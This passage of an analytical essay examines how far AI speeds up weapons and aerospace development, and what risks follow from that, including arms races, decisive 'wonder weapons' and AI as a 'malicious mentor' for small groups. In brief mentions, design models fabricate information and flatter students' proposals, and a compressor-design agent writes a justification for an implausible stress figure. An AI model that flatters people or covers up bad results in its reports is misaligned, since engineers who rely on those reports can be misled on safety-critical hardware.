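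Problems began in the second week, when the teams moved on to detailed drawings, parts orders and combustor prototypes. They found that the models made things up, agreed too readily with the students' proposals, and reasoned poorly about how physical objects behave. Checking for these errors slowed the students down, and they lost trust in the models. Elizabeth Tupaj, a member of 811 Crew, concluded that AI is good at finding and organising information but "can't do design". John Zhang, a teaching assistant, noticed that some students never went back to the tools after getting poor answers early on, so the teams may have got less help from the AI than it could have given.

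Suppliers caused delays that the models could do little about. AI searches found companies that did not know the students and had no interest in their deadline, and the parts came from companies where team members already had personal contacts. Fast and Fractured lost time to supplier problems week after week. Spakovszky concluded that AI can substantially speed up the engineering of safety-critical hardware, but that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, still determined the pace.

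811 Crew, which resisted using AI throughout, included mechanical engineers who could build things and aerospace engineers who had taken classes on gas turbines. The organisers found that results across the competition rose strongly with year of study. The win is therefore weak evidence about the effect of AI, because the team that used less of it also knew more about engines. Professor Andreea Bobu, one of the organisers, thought that scepticism about AI had slowed 811 Crew, and that the fastest team in the four-week sprint was experienced and also relied heavily on AI. Two teams are too few to separate the effects of AI and expertise, and MIT did not run any teams without access to AI.

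### Designs that exist only on computers

In May 2026 GE Aerospace (2026) announced that its researchers had built a generative AI app and used it to produce a preliminary layout for a hypersonic ramjet, one for flight above five times the speed of sound. A ramjet is a jet engine with no rotating compressor; the aircraft's own speed forces air in and compresses it. The app took seconds, compared with the weeks or months that GE says such a study usually takes. GE also says the layout met all the requirements, including several flight conditions at once.

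Military + Aerospace Electronics' *GE Aerospace demonstrates AI-assisted hypersonic propulsion design* explains why this work normally takes weeks. Teams model the airflow and assess performance under one set of flight conditions after another, while balancing combustion, heat, drag and steady airflow. A generative model of the kind described in the previous section can return candidates in seconds once it has learned from enough examples, so GE's figure is believable for that step. The figure leaves out the time to build and train the app, as well as the engineers' review of the layouts, which is likely to take much longer than a few seconds.

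GE says engineers reach "a similar result" sooner, not that they design a better engine. The app could still lead to one, because a team that can look at hundreds of layouts may find a better starting point than a team with time for five. The starting point matters because engineers settle much of an aircraft's lifetime cost in the first stages of design. GE completed design studies, as it states in the title of its announcement, but it has not reported any hardware or compared the layout with a test.

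The Russian project has produced a drawing tool for one kind of part, although its backers have made larger claims for it. In May 2026 Vadim Badekha, head of the state-controlled United Aircraft Corporation, told an industry conference about a pilot project that uses GigaChat, the language model of the Russian bank Sberbank. The headline of a report in the Moscow business newspaper Ведомости, *ОАК спроектирует самолеты с использованием ИИ от «Сбера»* (2026), refers to designing aircraft, but Badekha spoke of designing parts.

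CNews' *Российским инженерам-авиаконструкторам поможет проект «Комплекс» на базе «ГигаЧат»* (2026) reports Sberbank's account of Kompleks, a system that connects GigaChat to T-FLEX, a Russian engineering program, and to a search tool that finds relevant passages in technical standards and gives them to the model. The system can draft the technical specification for a part and then generate its 3D shape, which an engineer would otherwise draw by hand. So far the developers have a demonstrator that generates wing ribs for a training aircraft. Ribs are the crosswise parts that hold a wing's shape and pass loads between its skin and its main beams.

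Badekha said that the system made work on a standard rib with its fasteners 11 times faster. In September, Sberbank executive Alexander Vedyakhin said the comparison was with the standard process, carried out by a person without AI, according to Gazeta.ru's *В Сбере рассказали о применении ИИ в российском авиастроении* (2026). That baseline is clear but generous, because engineers can also write an ordinary template for a standard rib that redraws the shape when they change a few dimensions. A comparison with such a template would show more clearly what the language model adds. Neither Badekha nor Vedyakhin gave the hours behind the ratio or said whether those hours include checking the result.

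The drawing also doesn't show whether the rib is strong enough, which is the hardest question about a rib. Badekha said that using AI in strength and aerodynamic calculations was the next step. A sceptical column, Ведомости's *Нарисует* (2026), complained that he had not made clear what design problem the AI had solved or how its work compared with a person's, and noted that the industry is short of human engineers. In October, Udinmwen's *Russian aerospace maker turns to local AI for aircraft design* (2026) reported that aerospace calculations that used to take months now take days. The article's headline links that saving to the replacement of Western software on 4,000 engineering computers, so it should not be credited to GigaChat.

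### Which savings hold up?

| Project | Furthest stage reported | Time claimed | Compared with | Likely main source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aires Tide | Smaller versions dropped from a balloon | Five months; "seven times faster" | About two years; "traditional manufacturing" | Printing and AI-run simulation together |
| Venom | Prototype flown | 71 days | No baseline from the makers | Printed airframe and reused systems |
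| JARVIS Challenge | Two engines tested, one with net thrust | Four weeks for design and a small combustor | None | AI in early design, but manufacturing set the pace |
| GE ramjet | Layout on a computer | Seconds | Weeks or months | Generative AI |
| GigaChat ribs | Drawings on a computer | 11 times faster | A person without AI | Automated drawing |

Aires Tide has the best evidence of a large saving on a whole development project. The laboratories built several vehicles, tested them under their agency's public deadlines, and had records of similar work for comparison. Even when the count runs until the balloon drops, which is the less favorable measure, they worked more than three times as fast as usual. It is uncertain how much of this was due to AI. 3D printing accounts for the six-day print and probably for most of the fall in the cost of each vehicle. AI contributed in the months before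 printing, when the model set up and ran simulations for the engineers, but no laboratory has reported how long that stage would have taken without it.

Mach developed Venom quickly mostly because it used digital manufacturing and parts it already had. This is evidence that a small company can get a prototype into the air quickly, but only weak evidence that AI saves time.

The GE and GigaChat figures are company claims about single tasks. Both are plausible, and in both cases AI did the work that the company timed. They are also the largest ratios in the table, probably because a team can report a larger speedup when it times less of the job. For example, an engineer who gets a rib drawing eleven times sooner still has to check whether the rib is strong enough.

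To measure AI's contribution, someone would have to give two similar teams the same requirements, printers and suppliers, and let only one use AI. MIT came closest, and its organisers have a record of every prompt, but they gave all seven teams the same tools.

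## How much sooner does a finished weapon or aircraft arrive?

When engineers speed up one stage of a project, the other stages still take as long as they did before. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point in 1967 about machines with many processors, and his formula, Amdahl's law, works for any series of tasks. If one stage takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

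S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a stage that takes a fraction p of the total time becomes s times faster, it takes p/s of the original total, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speedup, S, cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), even if the faster stage takes no time at all.

Suppose a missile programme lasts ten years, design analysis takes up 30% of that time (an invented share), and AI makes the analysis 100 times faster. Three years of analysis become eleven days, but the programme still takes a little over seven years, so it runs only 1.4 times faster. Making the analysis a million times faster would save only another eleven days.

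The law can also be used to check a claimed speedup. Unchanged work has to fit inside the new schedule, so if a project runs seven times faster, that work took up at most one seventh of the old schedule. The team must have sped up or dropped the rest, and design calculations rarely fill six sevenths of a project. NNSA's claim of "seven times faster" for Aires Tide is believable only because the laboratories also printed the body in under a week.

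Amdahl's formula assumes that the stages follow one another. If a supplier is making the engine while the analysts work, and the engine takes longer, faster analysis saves no time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI-assisted work. AI agents take the place of processors, and the part that stays slow is the unfamiliar decisions that people must make themselves. The paper also mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which is the observation that people often use extra capacity to do more work in the same time. A design team might compare 5,000 wings instead of 50 and deliver a better aircraft on the same date.

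### Where the years go

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, reviews the costliest weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes. Major programmes take just over 12 years on average to go from programme start to initial operational capability, when some units have the system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 that had reached this point took 11 years on average, and the 17 others with a date are scheduled to take more than 12. GAO expects the average to rise, partly because six delayed programmes do not have new dates.

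The T-7A, a jet for training US Air Force pilots, shows how much time better design tools can save in developing an aircraft. Boeing developed it around a detailed digital model, which was not AI, but people expected the same kind of saving from it. Aviation Week reported that workers joined the fuselage sections of the prototype in 30 minutes instead of the usual 24 hours, and that the Air Force expected to start production within five years of awarding the contract. The actual dates come from the Air Force and its auditors and testers, including GAO and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, in its report *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*.

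| Date | T-7A milestone |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The Air Force starts work on a new trainer |
| Late 2016 | Boeing completes two prototypes |
| September 2018 | The Air Force awards the contract |
| June 2023 | First test flight of an aircraft built to the production design |
| April 2026 | The Air Force approves early production |
| April 2028 | Planned end of most developmental testing |
| May 2029 | Planned end of the remaining tests |

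Joining the fuselage became 48 times faster, which saves less than a day per aircraft. Production started about seven and a half years after the contract instead of five. GAO gives three main reasons for the latest delays in testing: the engineers needed to do more analysis, the software took longer than expected, and the test aircraft were often unavailable because the programme lacked spare parts and had problems with maintenance staff. AI might well help with the analysis and the software, but it can't do much about a shortage of spare parts. The flight simulators also had trouble with their projectors, and the programme switched to a less mature model.

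The Air Force is also having Boeing convert two 747-8 airliners into presidential aircraft called VC-25Bs. Boeing finished the final configuration in October 2025, about six years after the review at which engineers are supposed to settle a design. Part of that delay was design work, which AI might shorten. But workers also have to make wiring bundles, correct defects in earlier structural changes and repair cracks. The programme must prove that the aircraft are airworthy under 80 separate certification plans, of which the Air Force had approved seven by October 2025. Boeing is almost three years behind schedule, and officials told GAO that their biggest worry was the short time left for testing.

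Testing can also uncover a problem that nobody predicted. The Army's Precision Strike Missile had been through 11 flight tests when it entered production in July 2025. It then failed in the first phase of operational testing, when the Army tries a weapon under realistic conditions. The Army has since fixed the problems, but fixing them delayed the decision on full-rate production by six months.

New technology takes years to mature. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and early fielding is supposed to take programmes no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on that route started with immature technologies, and seven of the eight still on it have not finished developing them. The F-15EX fighter, which started with mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

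Much of this work needs time on a machine. To learn how long a turbine blade will last, engineers bend metal specimens back and forth until they break. A machine that does this 50 times a second needs 2.3 days to reach ten million cycles and about 230 days to reach a billion. More machines let a laboratory test more specimens at once, but each test takes just as long.

After a design passes its tests, factories have to build it in quantity, and units have to learn to use it. The Army's CH-47F Block II upgrades a helicopter that has been in service for more than 60 years. By mid-2026 the Army had received six of the first twelve, and it plans to equip one brigade by fiscal year 2028 and a second by 2030.

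Design does matter in some of GAO's cases. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate from 20 ships to two after years of design changes, and an Air Force official recommended cancelling a control system for GPS satellites that had taken 13 years and more than $7 billion. Good AI tools might have helped both programmes. But engineers on the T-7A, the VC-25B and the missile solved one problem and then waited for a part, a test or an approval.

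### AI and the paperwork of flight testing

Some of the remaining work is writing. Before a test aircraft takes off, engineers write a test plan, analyse the hazards and decide what to measure. Cloys's *From weeks to minutes*, an article from the Air Force Test Center, describes the AI Flight Test Assistant (AFTA), which drafts these documents from reference material engineers give it. More than 800 people in the department have tried it.

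One tester used AFTA to draft the measures for an operational test, a job that used to take more than 20 hours. The tester spent less than five minutes on the inputs, and the draft was ready in under two hours. Another user built a generator that drafts rough cost estimates in less than a minute. Each estimate used to take several people hours.

These times cover only first drafts. Jordan Conner, who led AFTA's development, says that engineers "still must review everything" and finish the document themselves. If reviewing and finishing takes ten hours with or without the tool (an invented figure), cutting the drafting from 20 hours to two shortens the whole job from 30 hours to 12, which makes it 2.5 times faster rather than ten. The test of a T-7A also happens sooner only if the aircraft was waiting for the document and not, for example, for a spare part.

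Hazard analysis needs the most care, because a well-written draft can still omit an important hazard. The compressor-design agent described earlier wrote a justification for an implausible stress figure, and a tired reviewer might accept a similar justification in a test plan. The Air Force has published the time saved, but no comparison of errors in documents written with and without the tool.

### Slow testing as an operational risk

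In a January 2026 speech, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for adopting AI across the military. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account of the speech, Hegseth said that barriers in data sharing, security approval, contracting, and test and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In other words, commanders should weigh a slow test like any other danger to their troops.

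Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary of the department's AI strategy, describes a Barrier Removal Board that meets every month and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The strategy also calls for the military to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It mainly covers AI systems, so it does not generally exempt aircraft and missiles from testing. Federal law still bars major weapons from full-rate production until they complete initial operational testing.

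The memo's case for speed is that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Another argument is that troops keep using old equipment while they wait for new equipment, which GAO itself counts as a harm of every month of delay. The T-7A's managers defend starting production before they finish testing on the same grounds. They say that the T-38, the jet it replaces, is more than 60 years old and that pilots run risks by flying it. Early fielding can work. The Army started receiving an early version of the Precision Strike Missile in September 2023, almost two years before the missile entered production, and officials say it has since performed well in combat.

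Programmes can also learn more from each test, and *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* (Mortin, 2026) describes how the Army does this. In one case, a simulation predicted more than 300 component failures in a circuit card, and engineers redesigned the card before testing it. Mortin also says a programme that combines all its data statistically could cut physical testing by 60% or more.

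A reliability test shows how that could happen. By the rule from the GKN example, a missile needs 29 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it works at least 90% of the time. Suppose engineers decide that earlier component tests and simulations are worth 18 successes. They then need only 11 flights, a cut of 62%. This is sound only if the earlier evidence deserves that much credit. If the simulation leaves out a way the missile can fail, the engineers have given it too much credit and have fewer flights in which to discover the problem. Mortin, whose centre supplies these methods, says that the policy "does not call for cutting corners", but the board's power to waive requirements makes it easier to do so.

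A service can waste money when it buys equipment before proving that it works. According to GAO, the Army has almost 10,000 early IVAS headsets, which display information in front of a soldier's eyes, but they fall short of what soldiers need. The Army will store them instead of issuing them, though testers may use some. Buying too early could also put lives at risk. When the Air Force decided on T-7A production, it had not yet fully qualified the aircraft's crew escape system. Rodney Stevens, who runs the Air Force's training programmes, told Janes (2026) that the service is managing problems in phases as testing uncovers them. This limits the damage, though the Air Force may have to modify aircraft it has already bought. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a further danger for AI systems, which is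 that an enemy could exploit weaknesses that hurried users had not found.

Testing earlier can speed up development without reducing the amount of testing. Bain's *Engineering Speed Is Reshaping Defense Competition* (2026) argues that many defence companies rely too much on digital models at the start, and that physical prototypes reveal problems with suppliers, manufacturing and software that the models often miss. Bain says that some companies have cut development time by as much as 50%, mostly with smaller teams, fewer approvals and earlier hardware tests. However, Bain sells such advice, and the company in its main example had only "identified opportunities" to halve the schedule. GAO, which does not sell such advice, also recommends building a basic version early and improving it with users' feedback.

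### Could better thinking replace experiments?

The estimates so far assume that testing stays the same, but some writers expect that a much more capable AI would need far fewer tests. If three of the seven remaining years in the ten-year programme go on tests and four on suppliers, factories and training, cutting test time by 60% would shorten the programme to 5.2 years. Eliminating tests would shorten it to four. To get much below that, AI would also have to speed up the building, as in scenarios where robots build robots.

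Sceptics doubt that simulation can go so far. Engineers have known the equations of airflow since the nineteenth century, but solving them in full detail can take too much computation. By a standard estimate, the computation needed to simulate every swirl in a turbulent flow rises with the cube of the Reynolds number, which grows with the size and speed of the object. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number about a hundred times that of a small drone, so the full calculation takes about a million times as much computation. Engineers use approximations instead and compare the results with measurements in real air. The exact equation for electrons in a material is even harder to solve. One pair of atoms in table salt has 28 electrons, and describing their joint state on a coarse grid, with ten points along each axis, takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

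A more capable AI might find better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they can get. Engineers also don't need exact answers to reject a bad design. But even a perfect simulation needs the right inputs. A 3D-printed aluminium bracket may contain a pore that weakens it, and an AI can't work out where the pore is from the general properties of aluminium, so someone has to scan the bracket or break it.

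DeBardeleben (2026), a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes this argument furthest in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. The paper argues that if AI beat people at nearly all scientific work done on a computer, science would be held back by choosing what to study, access to physical experiments, working out what the evidence supports, and the need for institutions that can answer for their decisions. DeBardeleben raises the objection that a very capable AI would also be better at choosing and checking. It would, but it still couldn't use a measurement that nobody had made. Los Alamos owns facilities that would become more valuable in this future, so DeBardeleben has an interest in the conclusion, though the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

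Mathematics offers some evidence for this view because a computer can check the answers. DeBardeleben cites a public table that lists the largest known graph (a network of points and links) in each of 126 categories. Contributors replaced records in 80 of those categories, 192 times in all, between January and early October 2026. The log is incomplete and doesn't prove that AI caused the burst, but nothing comparable has happened in hardware programmes. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that research fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how far they can remove delays in checking results. Some laboratories already sell experiments that a program can order.

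The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that many limits on AI lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Organisations have to change how they work, and laws may have to change too. The two expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing fast, and in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that the transformation will take decades. One obstacle is tacit knowledge, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their point that much of what an organisation knows "is not written down". GKN's written procedure had gaps of this kind, but the researchers filled them within one project, so tacit knowledge may slow AI less in a single well-defined task than across a whole factory.

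*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the best-known reply. It is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. They accept Amdahl's point and illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. They then argue that a better thinker can also shorten the hour in the shop, which stands for time spent on experiments. It can find the answer in old data, replace a slow test with a faster one, run many rough tests at once, or build something that works whatever the answer turns out to be.

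Engineers already speed up some fatigue tests. Ultrasonic machines can bend a metal specimen 20,000 times a second, completing a billion cycles in about 14 hours instead of 230 days. But bending metal that fast can heat it and change how it breaks, so engineers have to check the quick test against the slow one. Designing an aircraft for every possible outcome is hard because each precaution adds weight, and that weight grows when the rest of the design adjusts, as happened with the camera drone.

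Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are weaker than they look. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year plan, or about 15% faster, even though scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment. The larger gain came afterwards, and a laboratory can now read a human genome in about a day. This suggests that the first weapon of a new type would have to wait for people or machines to build the test equipment, and later ones would arrive much faster. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little data, but his theory describes gravity everywhere, whereas the strength of a turbine blade depends on how a particular factory cast it. Space-probe engineers do think hard to avoid failed launches, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, but they also spend months shaking the probe and testing it in vacuum chambers.

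In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan debates the question with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI. They agree that if AI trained on games and simulations did well at messy real-world tasks, that would be strong evidence against a speed limit. It may take decades for every hospital and law firm to adopt AI, but Cotra worries that a dangerous use needs only one early adopter, who may not care about regulations. A weapon maker who ignores the certification rules saves the years they take, but is still limited by physics and by how fast a factory can build the weapon.

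Physical tests can also get faster without simulation. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that AI could make thinking tasks in biomedical research about 100 times faster and physical tasks about 25 times faster. At those rates the ten-year programme would take less than four months. But laboratory robots are fast because they handle thousands of small, identical samples, and a flight-test programme may have only five aircraft, so flight tests may not speed up as much.

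That difference is smaller for cheap weapons. A company building expendable drones can fly ten at once, crash a few and change the next batch. It needs no crew escape system or years of pilot training. Bain notes that engineers in Ukraine often update drone software within days. Venom's makers flew a prototype strike aircraft after 71 days. If design and software take up 60% of a one-year drone project, and AI makes them ten times faster, the drone is ready in five and a half months. These shares are invented too, but they show why AI could halve the wait for a small drone while taking only a few years off a fighter.

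## What dangers come from people using AI to develop weapons faster?

If AI halves the wait for a small drone and takes a few years off the development of a fighter, governments will get some weapons sooner, and so will their rivals. Security researchers worry that this will drive states into arms races, give one state weapons nobody else can counter, and let small groups do harm that only states could do before. In each case, people choose the aims and AI does part of the engineering.

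### Arms races

A state that learns of a rival's new weapon needs time to work out what the weapon does and develop a response. According to the arms-race argument, faster development shortens this time, so states that fear being unprepared will start their own programmes earlier and drop checks that slow them down, and their rivals will do the same.

Faster development does not always leave a rival exposed for longer. Suppose a weapon takes D years to develop, the rival notices the programme after d years, and the rival then needs R years to field a counter. The rival is exposed for

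G = d + R − D

Major US weapons take about 12 years to develop. Suppose a rival notices the program after three years and then needs ten years to build a counter. The counter arrives a year after the weapon, so the rival is exposed for one year. If AI halves both sides' development times, the weapon takes six years and the counter five, but the exposure grows to two years because the rival still takes three years to notice. When the counter takes longer to develop than the weapon, the same halving helps the rival. With a 16-year counter, the exposure falls from seven years to five.

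The US project Open Arsenal aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years", according to Hegseth's strategy memo of January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), which lists it among seven "pace-setting projects". The project starts from technical intelligence, meaning information about how foreign equipment works. Cameron Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that the project breaks down barriers between data that the armed forces and the intelligence agencies hold under separate laws.

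A timescale of hours is believable for software changes. Engineers who learn how a rival's drone communicates might update a jammer the same day. They could not field a new missile that quickly, because faster analysis does not speed up manufacturing or testing.

The department has not publicly shown that the project can do either. In May, Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) described one of the seven projects, a platform that gives staff access to generative AI, as rolled out, and said that Open Arsenal "will" speed things up. The memo had called for a first demonstration of each project to users within six months. In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed that deadline and had not said where the projects stood.

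Hegseth is also open in the memo about trading safety for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have used "alignment" as AI researchers do, to mean that a system does what people intend, or he may have meant only agreement among offices. The memo tells officials to rank projects by speed and impact but names no measure of failures or accidents.

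Some of the Pentagon's checks on AI are already weak. In October GAO reported on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials surveyed said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, though a careful team ought to find some. The office in charge of the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

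This is weak evidence that a race causes the neglect. GAO looked at systems that contain AI, some at an early stage, rather than weapons that AI helped to design. The council that coordinates the principles stopped meeting in late 2024, more than a year before Hegseth's memo, and officials blamed other priorities.

Experts disagree about whether speed is the danger. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners, and that the resulting harm will grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states cannot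 tell how far their rivals have progressed, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but states keep most weapons programmes secret.

Game theory helps explain why secrecy matters. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Cooperation gives the most economic growth in this model, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

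Rivals who meet year after year can do better, because a state that breaks a deal can expect the other to respond. Take invented yearly payoffs of 3 to each state if both hold back, 1 to each if both race, and 5 to a state that races while the other holds back. Breaking the deal pays 5 a year until the rival notices and 1 a year afterwards. If noticing takes k years, and a state values each year at a fraction w of the year before, holding back pays at least as well when

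w^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If the rival notices within a year, a state holds back only when w is at least 0.5. If noticing takes three years, w has to be at least 0.79, so only a patient state holds back. Three years of secrecy are also more useful to a state whose engineers can finish a weapon in that time.

A state can also lose time by skipping checks. Kane and Chaudhry argue that when nobody has mapped how an AI model fails, military users learn to distrust it and work around it. That gives a state a selfish reason to keep testing, even in a race.

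### Could faster weapons development deter rivals?

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, argues in War on the Rocks that fielding weapons quickly can prevent an arms race. He says that if the United States can quickly field "bespoke" nuclear weapons, meaning weapons tailored to a particular threat, its rivals have less reason to introduce new kinds of their own. A rival might build a new kind of weapon to gain an advantage that lasts until the United States can respond. If the response takes two years instead of twelve, the advantage may not be worth the expense. In the formula above, Williams wants to make R small.

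He says that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, not an arms race. The distinction has some merit, because a country that could build a weapon quickly might deter others without building it. Leaving that ability unused also costs less than keeping a stockpile and carries less risk of an accidental launch.

But a rival can't easily tell whether a country wants to develop weapons quickly to counter new threats or to launch a surprise attack. The laboratories and printers that would produce an American counter in two years could also produce a new American weapon in that time. Russia and China could reasonably respond by building the same capacity, and then each side would depend on noticing the other's programmes in time to respond. Williams does not discuss this possibility in detail.

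Deterrence also depends on what rivals believe, and so far they have seen little. Aires Tide is not a weapon, and reports describe only drops of smaller versions from a balloon. NNSA makes only the explosive part of a nuclear weapon, while the Pentagon supplies the missile or aircraft, so NNSA can't deliver the whole system quickly on its own.

Critics of smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons have long worried that leaders would be more willing to use them. Supporters reply that a threat deters only if the other side thinks someone might carry it out. Nobody can settle this by experiment. Williams wants AI to help design weapons but says only the President may decide to use them. That addresses the fear that a machine might launch a weapon, but not the worry that a president might be more willing to use a smaller or more specialised one.

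### A weapon nobody can counter

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI raises five national security problems. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which summarises a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, lists them as the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", wider shifts in the balance of power, non-experts gaining the ability to make dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

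Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is software so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy could not strike back in the same way. At the extreme, a wonder weapon could give one actor what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. A weapon would give a state that much power only if rivals failed to copy or counter it in time, and if the state could make enough of it and trusted it enough to risk a war.

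Production is an obstacle for most physical weapons. The Department of War (2026) told Congress in March 2026 that China has up to 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. Much of that capacity builds merchant ships, but a better American warship design would still have to wait for a shipyard. New technology may also fail to mature, and GAO found that programmes it reviewed on the Pentagon's fast route were ending without anything the services could field. The production objection is much weaker against Mitre's own example, because a state can copy software at almost no cost.

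Keeping the weapon secret is hard too. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one it had built with help from spies inside the American project. Secrecy can also reduce a weapon's value, because a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. A military that tries the weapon on the real target may reveal it, and if the weapon depends on a flaw in the enemy's software, the enemy can then repair the flaw.

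James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that AGI will not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attack would be enormously complex, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect computers from outside networks and keep several ways of delivering a warhead. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker destroys each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

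0.99^200 ≈ 13%

If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, two survive on average. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need 99.95% reliability against each weapon, assuming each attack succeeds or fails independently. AI might find one flaw shared by all 200 that makes them fail together. But then a single repair, or a single mistake by the attacker about the flaw, could save them all.

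Fearon's argument applies to countries with nuclear weapons, and only nine have them. A state with a large lead in ordinary weapons could still threaten countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. But being first may not be enough even to threaten these countries. Mitre cites historical work by Michael Horowitz suggesting that armed forces gain more from adopting a technology widely than from inventing it first.

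Leaders might still act on a wonder weapon that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Suppose a state expects to lose L if its rival gains such a weapon, and C if it attacks the rival's programme now. If the state is confident that the attack would work, it has a motive to attack once it puts the chance of the rival succeeding above C/L. If L is five times C, any estimate above 20% is enough, even if the true chance is zero.

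RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised a simulated National Security Advisor during an AI crisis. Those who believed there was an advantage in moving first favoured bypassing normal government processes. People may behave differently in office than in an exercise, but a race could weaken checks in this way before anyone has built the weapon.

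According to RAND's page for his testimony, Mitre advised the US government to look for possible paths to a wonder weapon and to prepare for China getting ahead. A rival that sees the search may start its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer making the country better able to withstand a rival's advances, by protecting its AI industry and developing countermeasures. In the calculation above, this lowers L, the expected loss. If L halves, a state would need to believe the rival had a 40% chance of succeeding before an attack looked worthwhile.

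### Cheap weapons

Some writers on AI risk worry more about small groups than about states. Mostly governments have had the most destructive weapons, because building them takes money, rare skills and heavy industry. AI can supply some of the skills. Models of a given ability also tend to get cheaper to run, so abilities that only a few companies can offer today may become available to almost anyone, including people who want to kill as many people as they can.

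Governments once treated strong encryption as a military technology, but cheap computers made it widely available. Weapons developed with AI could spread in a similar way, especially harmful software, which people can copy as easily as encryption. Physical weapons have to be made, so a group with perfect advice on nuclear weapons would still lack the material and the industrial plants. Skill is a larger part of the difficulty with biological weapons, so advice from AI could help more there.

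Mitre uses the term "malicious mentor" for an AI that guides non-experts through making a weapon. He adds that building a weapon takes more than knowing how, though AI agents may also help with some of the steps. Fearon thinks the spread of mass-casualty weapons to individuals and small groups is a bigger threat than an AI-enabled war between great powers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its biological attacks failed, partly because its members did not understand what they were working with. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with an impure chemical weapon. Better advice might have made the attack far deadlier. But lack of skill was not the cult's only obstacle, since it had already destroyed an earlier supply because it feared discovery by the police.

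In a simple model of how these limits combine, a group must have enough skill, obtain the materials, raise the money and avoid detection, and its chance of doing each is independent of the others. All the percentages below are invented.

| Case | Skill | Materials | Money | Avoids detection | One group succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% | 2% |
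| AI supplies skill | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 1.6% | 15% |
| AI also helps police | 80% | 20% | 50% | 5% | 0.4% | 4% |

When AI supplies skill, a single group's chance of success rises eightfold but stays below 2%. Ten such groups together pose a serious risk. Better detection removes most of the increase. The risk would be higher than the table's estimates if AI also helped groups raise money or avoid the police, or if more groups tried because weapons had become easier to make.

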